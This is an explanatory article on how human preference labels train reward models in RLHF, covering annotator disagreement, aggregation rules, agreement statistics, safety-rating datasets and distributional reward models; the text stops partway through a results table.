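# Annotator disagreement, present consensus and the durability of norms in reward models

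## How human judgements become a reward model

Companies that build chatbots first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it with human judgements about its answers. People, usually called annotators, read two answers to the same request and say which is better, safer or less offensive. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the company uses its scores to train the chatbot further. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. It gives annotators, who often disagree with one another, some influence over a chatbot's style and how it handles moral and social questions.

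One request in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 such comparisons, is for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One candidate answer rejects physical discipline altogether, and the other describes some methods. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists this pair among those on which annotators made different choices. An annotator could choose based on tone or length, but the obvious difference between the answers is in the norms they reflect about how people may treat animals and what a chatbot should help with.

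Does the split on a pair like this show that the norm is contested, or only that the task was confusing? If every annotator had rejected the list of methods, would that show that people will still hold the norm in thirty years, so that a developer could safely build it into a model?

Answering either question requires defining several terms. A *norm* is a shared standard about what people, or AI systems, may or should do. A *contested norm* is one on which informed members of the population now take opposing positions. An item that is merely unclear or mislabelled does not count as contested. *Consensus* is near-universal acceptance of a norm in a stated population at a stated time. *Durability* is a norm's tendency to stay accepted over a stated period, under stated changes in information, generations and circumstances. *Agreement* is the degree to which an item's annotators gave it the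 same label. Five annotators can agree on an item even if their country is divided over it, and a norm that everyone now accepts may not be durable.

### From choices to scores

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) divides the pipeline into four steps: annotators rank answers, the developer aggregates their labels, the aggregated labels train a reward model, and the reward model's scores train the language model. Information about disagreement can be lost at any step.

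Annotators first compare answers on a form. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes scales of five or eight points that run from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Developers have commonly reduced these grades to a binary signal before training. The label is also only relative. An annotator who prefers the answer that rejects physical discipline has judged it better than the alternative, without saying whether it is good.

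Where several annotators judged the same pair, the developer usually takes the majority vote. A unanimous vote and a three-to-one vote then produce identical records in the training data. High disagreement can also keep a pair out of the data entirely. The original public release of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from Nvidia, omitted such samples, and Zhang and colleagues could study them only because the dataset's creators supported the release of the individual labels.

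Next comes the reward model itself, typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns a request and an answer into a single number. The standard way to fit it is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the probability that an annotator prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

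Rearranging the formula gives the reward gap implied by a preference level p, r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)). If 90 per cent of annotators prefer A, the gap is ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.20. If 60 per cent prefer A, it is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and an even split gives zero. Only the gaps are meaningful, because adding the same constant to every reward does not change any prediction.

Training adjusts rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each label adds a loss of ln(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. If ten annotators split nine to one and all ten labels go into the data, the total loss for that pair is smallest when the majority's answer scores exactly ln 9 higher than the other, so the best-fitting gap depends on the size of the minority. If the developer first replaces the ten labels with the majority's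 choice, the pair contributes the same loss term as one that split six to four, and its record no longer shows how many annotators disagreed. This loss keeps falling as the gap widens, but the other training data and the usual practice of a single pass through them keep the gap finite.

Keeping every label solves only part of the problem, because the percentage is ambiguous. A gap of 0.41 fits equally well a pair on which all annotators waver, each leaning slightly towards A, and a pair on which sixty people in a hundred firmly prefer A and forty firmly prefer B. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual reading of the model treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around one shared truth. That is reasonable for a question of arithmetic, but for one about disciplining pets it treats a real dispute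 as noise. This is part of the reason single-score models do poorly at telling divided pairs from agreed ones.

Halpern and colleagues argue that reward learning is a voting procedure, whether or not its designers think of it as one. They restate a theorem that identifies the voting rule. With unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the probability that a random annotator prefers the answer to a randomly drawn rival. If the developer first reduces the annotators' judgements on each pair of answers to a majority vote, training instead follows the Copeland rule, which ranks each answer by how many rivals it beats by majority.

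Copeland and Borda can pick different winners. Imagine 100 annotators and three answers to the question about pets: a flat refusal, advice on training without force, and a list of physical methods. Fifty-one annotators rank them in that order. The other forty-nine put the advice first, the list second and the refusal last. The refusal wins both of its contests by 51 to 49, so Copeland ranks it first. Its Borda score is only 0.51, while the advice, which 49 per cent prefer to the refusal and everyone prefers to the list, scores (0.49 + 1) / 2 = 0.745. Borda favours broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, which is attractive when a norm is contested, though critics have long objected that it favours blandness. Under either rule, the choice of aggregation method settles a moral disagreement that nobody has debated.

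In the last step, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, the trained model gives an answer with a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(β × reward), where β sets how hard training pushes towards reward. A high β magnifies small majorities. Suppose the starting model chooses equally often between only two answers, and their rewards differ by 0.41. With β at 1, the trained model gives the favoured answer 60 per cent of the time, which matches the share of annotators who preferred it. With β at 5 the figure is 88 per cent, and with β at 10 it is 98 per cent. A user who saw only the finished chatbot could easily mistake a 60 to 40 split for a settled matter.

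Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs. This doesn't change the labels or how they are aggregated, and Coyne holds that almost all of his analysis of annotators still applies. Developers also use language models for some of the judging, and Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He treats RLHF as one component of a longer process that now includes training on problems whose answers a program can check. These include mathematics problems but not moral questions such as whether one may hit a dog.

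### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the proportion of items on which annotators gave the same label. It overstates the reliability of datasets in which one label dominates. Two annotators who both call nearly everything safe will agree most of the time, even if neither reads the answers.

Cohen's kappa, a coefficient for two annotators, corrects for this. It compares observed agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

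kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates kappa's chance term by multiplying the two annotators' shares for each label and adding the products. Suppose two annotators label 100 answers, agree on 90 of them, and each call 90 per cent safe. By chance, they would both say "safe" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of cases and both say "unsafe" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, for a total chance agreement of 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each had called half the answers safe, the same 90 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.80.

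Statisticians call kappa's sensitivity to label imbalance the kappa paradox, and it matters for safety data, where harmful answers may be rare. A kappa of 0.44 may come from careless annotators or from careful ones who rarely see an unsafe answer. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) recommends reporting label imbalance and confidence intervals with any coefficient, and notes that the usual thresholds are not universally accepted.

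Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of annotators, handles missing labels, and can give small differences on a rating scale less weight than large ones. In the example above, alpha is about 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

Real preference data score low on such measures. For MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa (a version that gives partial credit for near agreement) of 0.268 and class about 39 per cent of pairs as diverging. For HelpSteer2, where three to five annotators rated each answer, the figures are 0.389 and 24 per cent. However, these figures describe whole datasets, and most of the pairs in them do not involve a contested norm.

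A single coefficient for a dataset also doesn't show whether disagreement is spread across all the answers or concentrated in some of them. Consider two sets of 100 answers, each judged by ten annotators. In the first set, every answer splits the annotators nine to one, and the majority chooses "safe" for half the answers. In the second, 64 answers are unanimous, half of them safe and half unsafe, and the other 36 split five to five. Both sets have an average agreement between pairs of annotators of 0.80, and both have a Fleiss' kappa, which extends the chance correction to more than two annotators, of 0.60.

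Flagging a norm as possibly contested therefore requires a measure of disagreement for each item. The obvious candidates are the majority's share, the entropy of the labels (zero when all are the same, one bit when two labels are equally common) and their variance. The table shows these values for ten annotators choosing between two answers, along with the difference in Bradley-Terry scores that fits each split.

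| Split | Majority share | Entropy (bits) | Variance | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | no finite value |
| 9–1 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 2.20 |
| 6–4 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 5–5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |

With two options the three measures put items in the same order, so the choice between them hardly matters. On rating scales the order can differ. If five annotators rate an answer 1 and five rate it 5, the entropy is 1 bit and the variance is 4. If the ratings are instead spread evenly, with two at each point from 1 to 5, the entropy rises to 2.32 bits and the variance falls to 2. Entropy ranks the evenly spread answer as more divided because it ignores the distance between ratings. Variance ranks the polarised answer as more divided, and that answer looks more like a contested norm. All three measures are coarse when there are few annotators. For example,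 four people choosing between two answers can only split 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2.

### What agreement means depends on the annotators' role

A high score on any of these measures shows that annotators gave the same label. The conclusions we can draw from that agreement depend on why the annotators were asked, and Coyne distinguishes three roles that developers tend to conflate.

Annotators may serve as *extensions* of the designers. Their job is to answer as the designers would if they had the time, and the designers may overrule any answer that gets this wrong. In their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers described the model as aligned to their own preferences. They chose annotators partly by how often their labels matched the researchers' own, with 75 per cent agreement as a soft cut-off. When annotators have this role, agreement shows that the instructions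 were clear and the selection worked. It is poor evidence about anyone else's norms, because the developer has turned away some of the people likely to disagree.

Annotators may instead supply *evidence*, and it matters what the evidence is about. On a factual question, such as a safe dose of a medicine, agreement suggests that they have converged on the truth. This reasoning goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem. If eleven people judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. The result depends heavily on independence, since annotators who share a mistake will agree on it.

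The evidence may also concern what a community believes or prefers. Coyne puts the question of whether an expression is offensive in this class. The goal is then to estimate a distribution of views, so a 60 to 40 split is a finding, and he considers agreement coefficients unsuitable as a test of quality. That seems right when annotators report their own views as a sample of the population. It is less clear when they are asked whether most people would take offence, because they are then all estimating the same quantity, and wide disagreement would suggest that some of them are estimating it badly.

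Finally, annotators may act as *authorities*. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. If they are a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer has agreed to be bound by their verdict, that verdict gives the developer a reason to act whether or not it is correct. He recommends this role for politically controversial questions, on which reasonable people persistently disagree. A unanimous verdict in this role is a decision that can settle what the chatbot should do now, but it does not prove any fact about the norm or show that later annotators would decide the same way.

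The ten identical labels on the question about pets could mean that the annotators followed company policy, that hitting animals is harmful, that the public disapproves of it, or that a representative body has ruled against it. Only the third interpretation directly concerns consensus, and the labels are evidence for it only if the annotators resemble the public.

In many pipelines, annotators are never told which role they have. InstructGPT's annotators were instructed to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but not told by whose standard. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain the low agreement that researchers often report. Two annotators with the same private view about hitting a dog may still disagree about the list of methods, because one rejects it as a matter of what she takes to be company policy and the other accepts it because he thinks few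 people in his town would object.

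## Which disagreements show that a norm is contested

Opposite labels don't always show that a norm is contested. One annotator may have clicked the wrong button, read an ambiguous request differently or preferred a shorter answer. Two annotators may also mean different things by a word such as "hateful". Researchers can't distinguish these cases from opposed views of what is acceptable using labels alone.

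### Five causes of a divided label

Some disagreements are mistakes: an annotator may misclick, misunderstand the instructions or overlook a fault in an answer. Zhang and colleagues give an example from HelpSteer2 in which a user asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a group in number theory. One answer names the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers and doesn't solve the problem, but an annotator without the mathematics could easily prefer it. Researchers can catch misclicks by asking the same person again some weeks later, since a random slip rarely recurs. An annotator who lacks the relevant knowledge may well repeat the error, so researchers also need to point out the fault and let annotators revise their choice.

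Even a low rate of labelling mistakes can produce a lot of apparent disagreement. Suppose all annotators agree about every item, but each picks the wrong one of two labels 10 per cent of the time. With ten annotators, 65 per cent of items will have at least one dissenting label (1 − 0.9^10), but only about 1 per cent will have four or more. A lone dissenter is therefore weak evidence of a contested norm, whereas mistakes alone would rarely produce a six-to-four split. With four annotators, as in MultiPref, the same error rate would produce some disagreement on 34 per cent of all items, including an even split on 5 per cent of all items.

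Annotators can disagree about answers to an unclear request without any of them making a mistake. In HelpSteer2, one user asks the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes the server in the first person, and the other prints the command prompt that someone using the database would see. Both are reasonable readings of the request. Researchers can test for this kind of disagreement by adding a sentence that says what the user wants and asking again. If the labels converge, the wording caused the split. Requests about moral questions need this test too. Some annotators may take "physically discipline your pet" to mean hitting it and others to mean a tug on the lead, so they could disagree about the answers while agreeing on whether each action is acceptable.

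Disagreement that comes from taste in style does not show that a norm is contested. A MultiPref user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. Someone can prefer the short answer without thinking that people who prefer the long one are doing anything wrong, which is the difference between a taste and a norm. Researchers can check whether a disagreement comes from taste in style by editing both answers to the same length and layout, or by asking annotators why they chose as they did.

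Different readings of a criterion are harder to distinguish from opposed norms. HateXplain is a dataset of online posts that annotators labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that annotators disagreed on 48.7 per cent of the dataset's 15,383 training posts. Of 950 test posts that divided annotators, 405 were labelled only "hate speech" or "offensive". The annotators apparently all objected to those 405 posts but differed over how bad a post must be to count as hate speech. The paper attributes this to genuine disagreement about the threshold, but people who condemn a post equally strongly can also give different names to the same degree of severity.

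If annotators disagree only because they read a term differently, a shared definition with examples should resolve the disagreement. But annotators who follow a definition may agree on the label while still disagreeing about the conduct, so researchers should also ask them directly whether the post is acceptable, or whether a chatbot should be allowed to write it.

Annotators can also disagree because they hold opposed views of what is acceptable. In one MultiPref example, a user wants ideas for a video game in which the player overthrows the US government. One answer refuses and the other enthusiastically helps. Two annotators can fully understand this request, agree that it concerns a game, and still disagree about whether a chatbot should help. Their choices would stay the same after repetition, clarification and rewriting, and they would justify them by incompatible standards. If many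 people rated how acceptable the helpful answer is, the ratings should also form two clusters, one at each end of the scale.

Several causes of disagreement can affect the same pair of responses, as when the refusal is also the longer one. A researcher then has to test for each cause in turn and see how much disagreement remains. Annotators' stated reasons are useful at every step, although people sometimes invent them after choosing.

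### Most divided preference pairs are not about norms

Zhang and colleagues used MultiPref and HelpSteer2 for what they believe to be the first study of why people disagree in general preference data. MultiPref's annotators chose the better of two answers or called them tied, and they marked any preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, annotators scored each answer separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences between scores.

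The 39 per cent of MultiPref and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 mentioned earlier are pairs on which annotators preferred different answers, excluding those where every label was a tie or a slight preference. A stricter count, limited to pairs on which some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other, gives 11 per cent of all pairs in MultiPref and 15 per cent in HelpSteer2. MultiPref therefore has more disagreement overall but less strong disagreement, though the two datasets measure strength differently.

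To find the causes, the researchers read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and developed ten categories. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they assigned the same causes. The version of the paper published in 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives the following shares of diverging pairs. The shares overlap because a pair can have several causes.

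| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

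Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Safety, which includes the request about disciplining pets, accounts for 16 per cent of diverging pairs in MultiPref and none in the HelpSteer2 sample. Pairs that diverge because of safety make up about 6 per cent of all MultiPref pairs, and those that diverge because of verbosity make up about 15 per cent. A developer who flagged every diverging pair as evidence of a contested norm would mostly be flagging differences in length, layout and interpretation.

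The 6 per cent is only a rough guide to the number of contested norms. Two annotators may agree that a chatbot should refuse but differ over whether the refusal should include a lecture, which can be a matter of tone. But some pairs outside the safety category raise moral questions. In one, a user asks why Latinos are privileged. One answer says that Latinos, like all people, can experience both privilege and oppression, and the other rejects the premise. An annotator's choice between these answers may well reflect a view about how to discuss ethnicity.

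The samples were also small. With 100 pairs, an observed share of 16 per cent is compatible with a true share of about 10 to 24 per cent. The coders agreed only moderately about causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. MultiPref takes some of its prompts from a dataset that Anthropic built for training harmless assistants, which may explain why safety appears there and not in HelpSteer2. Neither figure measures how often norms divide people in ordinary conversations with a chatbot.

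Zhang and colleagues also conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. They report that more than 75 per cent of the disagreements involve factors such as complexity, verbosity or unclear prompts. Their conclusion is less secure here because the coders inferred causes from the text of the answers, and almost any two answers differ in length or format. A misclick on the necklace question would look just like a preference for brevity. Researchers could distinguish the two only by repeating questions or asking annotators for their reasons.

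### Datasets built to keep disagreement about safety

Disagreements about norms are easier to study with items chosen for their moral or social content and with far more than four annotators per item. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For one set of 350 conversations, the researchers aimed for 120 annotators in the United States, recruited 123 and removed 19 for poor work. The results for this set come from the remaining 104, who each judged all 350 conversations. A separate set of 990 conversations had 173 annotators in India and the United States, with 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. Published counts of the annotators vary because they refer to different sets or to different stages of the study.

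Annotators answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" made their overall rating "unsafe". Just over 60 per cent of ratings were "safe", 33 per cent were "unsafe" and 6 per cent were "unsure". The clearest contrast was between the annotators and Google's own trust and safety experts, whose labels differed from the annotators' majority vote on 34 per cent of conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe" on 30 per cent of conversations, and the reverse was true on 4 per cent. The experts also write the guidelines for such ratings, so they may have been applying a policy while the other annotators reported their own reactions. If so, some of this large gap reflects different tasks.

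Differences between racial groups depended on the measure. A standard reliability coefficient showed significantly more agreement among Latine annotators than within other groups, while entropy and the size of the largest faction showed the most agreement among White annotators. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet separate sincere disagreement from careless work or badly designed questions. For example, one of their grounds for removing annotators was giving every conversation the same label, which catches people who weren't reading but would also exclude someone who sincerely found nothing unsafe.

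DIVE extends this approach to images. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in roughly equal numbers from 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity. The participants judged 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the image a model had generated from it, with 20 to 30 people judging each pair. They used a five-point scale to rate how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

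The differences between groups were statistically significant but small. The probability that a woman gave a higher personal harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For Black compared with White annotators it was 0.57, the largest gap between ethnic groups, and for the youngest compared with the oldest age group it was 0.503. When the question was about harm to others, which required annotators to predict what other people would object to, the figure for women compared with men fell to 0.52 and the figure for Black compared with White annotators fell to 0.53. Part of the difference therefore lay in personal reactions.

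The researchers found more cohesive groups when they combined characteristics such as race and age. They divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with outsiders, so a ratio above 1 means members agree more with each other than with outsiders. The ratio was about 1.4 for Black annotators aged 18 to 27, compared with about 1.0 for all annotators that age.

Small average differences can still change decisions about particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated a typical safety review by repeatedly drawing five annotators from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 images concerned with bias, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black annotators each tended to flag 24 to 28 (about 6 per cent) that the other panels passed. Reviewers trained in safety policy also missed many of the biased images that the diverse annotators considered harmful. The reviewers'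 backgrounds are unknown, so either the policy or their personal experience could explain this.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) measures how harmful people consider a request on its own, without an answer or image. The researchers had a language model write eleven versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from benign to plainly harmful, and selected 150 of these, most of them borderline. The same 100 people then rated every selected request from 0 to 100 according to their own values. A question about the weather marked the bottom of the scale and a request for help with trafficking children marked the top.

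Ratings depended much more on the content of a request than on who judged it. Features such as the type of harm and the values at stake explained 27 per cent of the variance, while the annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 per cent, or 6.9 per cent when the model included interactions between traits. People with more experience of online abuse and heavier users of social media gave higher ratings, while annotators who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. Race and ethnicity did not independently predict ratings, unlike in DIVE, where many of the images concerned racial and other bias.

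These percentages somewhat understate how much traits matter to disagreement. Total variance includes the differences between mild and severe requests, which are not disagreements between people. Removing the 27 per cent that content explains would raise the traits' share from 6.9 per cent to about 9 per cent of what remains. That share would rise further if the researchers could also remove the differences between requests that their features missed. Still, most of the disagreement is between people in the same measured group.

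Comparing men with women, or one ethnic group with another, can miss a contested norm if every group is evenly split on it. A large split on a single item also doesn't prove that annotators hold opposed values. PluriHarms annotators differed widely on a request for the objects that the academic literature most often records in self-harm incidents. An annotator who pictures a researcher asking could rate it very differently from one who pictures a teenager at risk, even if both hold the same norm about protecting vulnerable people. Telling annotators who is asking would test whether this explains the split.

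All three projects also chose material likely to cause disagreement. DICES used conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot, DIVE prioritized images on which earlier reviewers had split evenly, and PluriHarms oversampled borderline requests. Their disagreement rates therefore don't show how often people disagree about a chatbot's everyday answers.

### Opposition is different from spread

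With this many ratings per item, a researcher can look for two opposed camps, but variance and entropy are poor tools for the job because they measure how spread out the ratings are. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose the Opposition Index instead. It divides the rating scale into low, middle and high parts and uses the share of annotators in each:

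Index = 2 × min(low, high) × (1 − middle)

The smaller of the two outer shares limits the index, so the index is zero if nobody chose one of the ends of the scale. Doubling that share makes the index 1 when half the people choose each end. The last factor lowers the index as more people choose the middle.

Six annotators might rate how offensive a comment is from 0 to 4, where 0 and 1 count as low and 3 and 4 as high. The table compares two possible sets of ratings.

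| Ratings | Mean | Variance | Entropy (bits) | Opposition Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.46 | 0.17 |

The two sets have the same mean and variance (both variances become 1.2 with the small-sample correction that Zhang and Çöltekin apply). In the first set, half the annotators are on each side. In the second, the largest group is in the middle, with one annotator below and two above. By entropy, which ignores the distance between ratings, the second set is more divided. Only the index identifies the first set as the one that looks like a dispute.

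The index has its own weaknesses, especially when there are few annotators. If four people rate a comment 4 and a fifth accidentally clicks 0, the index rises from 0 to 0.4. With five annotators it can't exceed 0.8, because they can't divide evenly between the two ends of the scale. One of the three datasets that Zhang and Çöltekin studied contains about 106,000 comments rated for toxicity, most of which have only five ratings. The index also gives little weight to a small but determined minority. If nine people in ten rate an answer at one end of the scale and the tenth firmly rates it at the other, the index is 0.2, barely higher than for the second set in the table.

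Two clusters don't always reflect opposed norms. Zhang and Çöltekin reproduce a comment that criticises men for using insulting words about their girlfriends, and repeats those words. Three annotators called it inoffensive and two called it offensive, which gives the highest index possible with five people. The two who objected were probably reacting to the quoted insults, and the other three to the speaker's disapproval of them. Both groups may agree that men should not talk about women in this way. A high index is a good reason to ask annotators to explain their labels, but it can't show on its own whether they disagree about a norm.

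### Preserving disagreement or filtering it out

Developers must still decide what to do with items on which annotators disagree. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, defend keeping them. They use the term *human label variation* for legitimate disagreement, as opposed to labels caused by carelessness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface. Researchers first treated such disagreement as noise and later used it as a signal for improving models. Xu and colleagues want it treated as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*).

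They start from the growing influence of chatbots on people's decisions and political beliefs. Preference data are one of the main ways human values enter these systems, so a dataset that reduces several judgements to one label gives the model an artificial consensus. They conclude that developers should design for pluralism from the start, even at extra cost. They recommend recruiting annotators as carefully as survey respondents, releasing individual labels, and collecting ratings as well as comparisons. Where a single decision is unavoidable, they suggest following courts, which issue one binding ruling but publish the dissenting opinions.

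This defence doesn't depend on better benchmark scores, which is an advantage if the aim is fairness to people with minority views. It is less convincing as a reason to preserve all variation. Xu and colleagues include ambiguous tasks and differences in taste in their definition, and it is hard to see why a split over the length of an answer about necklaces would be worth preserving for its own sake. If a dispute about hitting dogs ended because everyone had learned more about its effects on them, the labels would vary less, but nothing of value need be lost. Fair representation of people's considered views seems to be what matters. Xu and colleagues also concede that legitimate variation remains difficult to tell from error in practice.

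The case for filtering is that incorrect labels teach a reward model the wrong preferences, and developers can't investigate the cause of every split in a dataset of millions of pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled 40 million preference pairs, largely from public sources, and trained their reward models on a curated subset of 26 million. First, human annotators checked a small portion of the data under a strict protocol, using search engines for factual claims and having code run to see whether it worked. Language models then labelled further pairs, guided by these human examples. The team automated the process for the remaining tens of millions, keeping a pair without further review if an existing reward model confidently predicted its recorded label.

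One of the resulting models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks for reward models. The best earlier open model in the comparison had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. A new model with only 1.7 billion also beat it, at 75.2. Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to the quality of the curation as well as to the amount of data. This is strong evidence that careful data selection improves reward models on questions with a correct answer.

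It is weaker evidence about moral questions. Each pair in the collection has one chosen and one rejected answer, so the automated check has no record of how annotators divided. The check compares the label with a model's prediction, and the two can conflict because the annotator made a mistake or holds an unusual view. The benchmarks are unlikely to reveal the loss of such views, since they mainly measure whether a model chooses the answer already marked as better. The team does record how controversial each pair is and adjusts its instructions to annotators accordingly. The same information could help a developer exempt disputed moral questions from the automated filter.

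Filtering out divided examples can even help people who want to protect minority views. Zhang and colleagues recommend it for general benchmarks in which a language model acts as judge, because the judge usually picks a winner even when annotators disagree. A chatbot that asks for clarification or follows a cautious refusal policy can then lose points for a defensible choice. But a developer can leave divided examples out of a benchmark or training run and still keep the individual labels, which take up little storage and are needed to test later why the annotators disagreed.

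## Reward models that predict disagreement

Most preference pairs have only one label, and the new answers a chatbot writes during training have none, so developers usually can't see whether people disagree about an answer. A reward model might be able to predict this disagreement. If it did so reliably, developers could use it to search millions of answers for norms that may be contested, at far lower cost than asking several people about each answer.

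### Small score gaps do not reveal a split

An ordinary reward model's scores might already be enough to predict disagreement, since annotators may be divided between two answers that it scores almost equally. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea with reward models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, using 500 MultiPref pairs that they had kept out of training. The table shows the average probability that each Bradley-Terry model gave to the answer it scored higher.

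| MultiPref test pairs | Number | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator opposed the majority's choice | 127 | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Most annotators called the pair a tie | 141 | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| Diverging | 178 | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Strongly diverging (a subset of the row above) | 74 | 0.820 | 0.690 |

The model trained on majority labels was as decisive on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. MultiPref has four annotators per pair, so at most three can favour the same answer when a pair diverges. The model's average preference probability of 0.798 on these pairs is therefore higher than the 0.75 that a three-to-one split would justify.

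Training on every label lowered the model's confidence on all kinds of pairs, so it still didn't separate them. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that the best-fitting gap depends on the size of the minority, because that calculation was for a pair whose own labels are in the training data. On a new pair, the model has to predict from the text alone that people will split, and it evidently hadn't learned to. Both models were less confident about pairs that most annotators called tied. A small gap seems to be a sign that people don't much mind which answer wins, rather than a sign that they disagree.

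Zhang and colleagues also measured detection directly, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen strongly divided pair as more divided than a randomly chosen agreed pair. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. When they used small score gaps as the sign of disagreement, the model trained on majority labels had an AUROC of 0.458, and the one trained on all labels had 0.438. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 0.482 and 0.489. Values below 0.5 mean that divided pairs tended to have slightly larger gaps than agreed ones, though with so few test pairs the difference from chance is hard to establish.

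Using a language model as a judge doesn't solve the problem either. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 73.8 per cent of MultiPref pairs where annotators' preferences diverged and 73.1 per cent of pairs where they agreed.

### A mean and a spread for each answer

A *distributional reward model* predicts a spread of scores for an answer instead of one number. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced an early version to study *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a label but is missing from the data, such as the criterion an annotator was applying. Its mean-variance model attributed 89 per cent of the variation in reward to the answers themselves when trained on labels about helpfulness, and 77 per cent when trained on labels about harmlessness. When trained on both kinds of labels together, it attributed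 only 53 per cent to the answers, which indicated that something outside the text was affecting people's choices.

Zhang and colleagues' own version works as follows. The model reads a request and an answer and predicts two numbers, a mean reward μ and a variance σ². Together these describe a bell curve of the rewards that different people would give the answer. For two answers A and B, the difference between their rewards also follows a bell curve:

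mean = μA − μB

variance = σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB

The correlation ρ reflects that someone who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other. During training, ρ is set in proportion to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie.

The next step turns this curve into predicted labels. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything above 1.5 as a significant preference for A. Negative differences work the same way for B. The area under the curve in each range is the predicted share of annotators who would choose that label. Here are the shares for two pairs whose answers have the same mean reward but different spreads.

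| Standard deviation of the difference | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tied | B slightly better | B significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0% |
| 2 | 23% | 17% | 20% | 17% | 23% |

A Bradley-Terry model would give both pairs a gap of zero. The mean-variance model can represent the first as a pair that most people find equally good and the second as one on which nearly half hold strong, opposite preferences. Training adjusts the means and variances to bring the predicted shares as close as possible to the shares in the annotators' labels. The model flags a pair as divided if the spreads are large compared with the gap between the means.

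Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier on the ratings of individual answers in HelpSteer2. It predicts what proportion of people would give an answer each rating from 1 to 5, and the joint probability of the two extreme ratings indicates disagreement. The table compares how well the models detect pairs of answers that strongly divided annotators (AUROC) and how often they pick the answer that annotators preferred (accuracy).

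| Reward model | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 AUROC | MultiPref accuracy | HelpSteer2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
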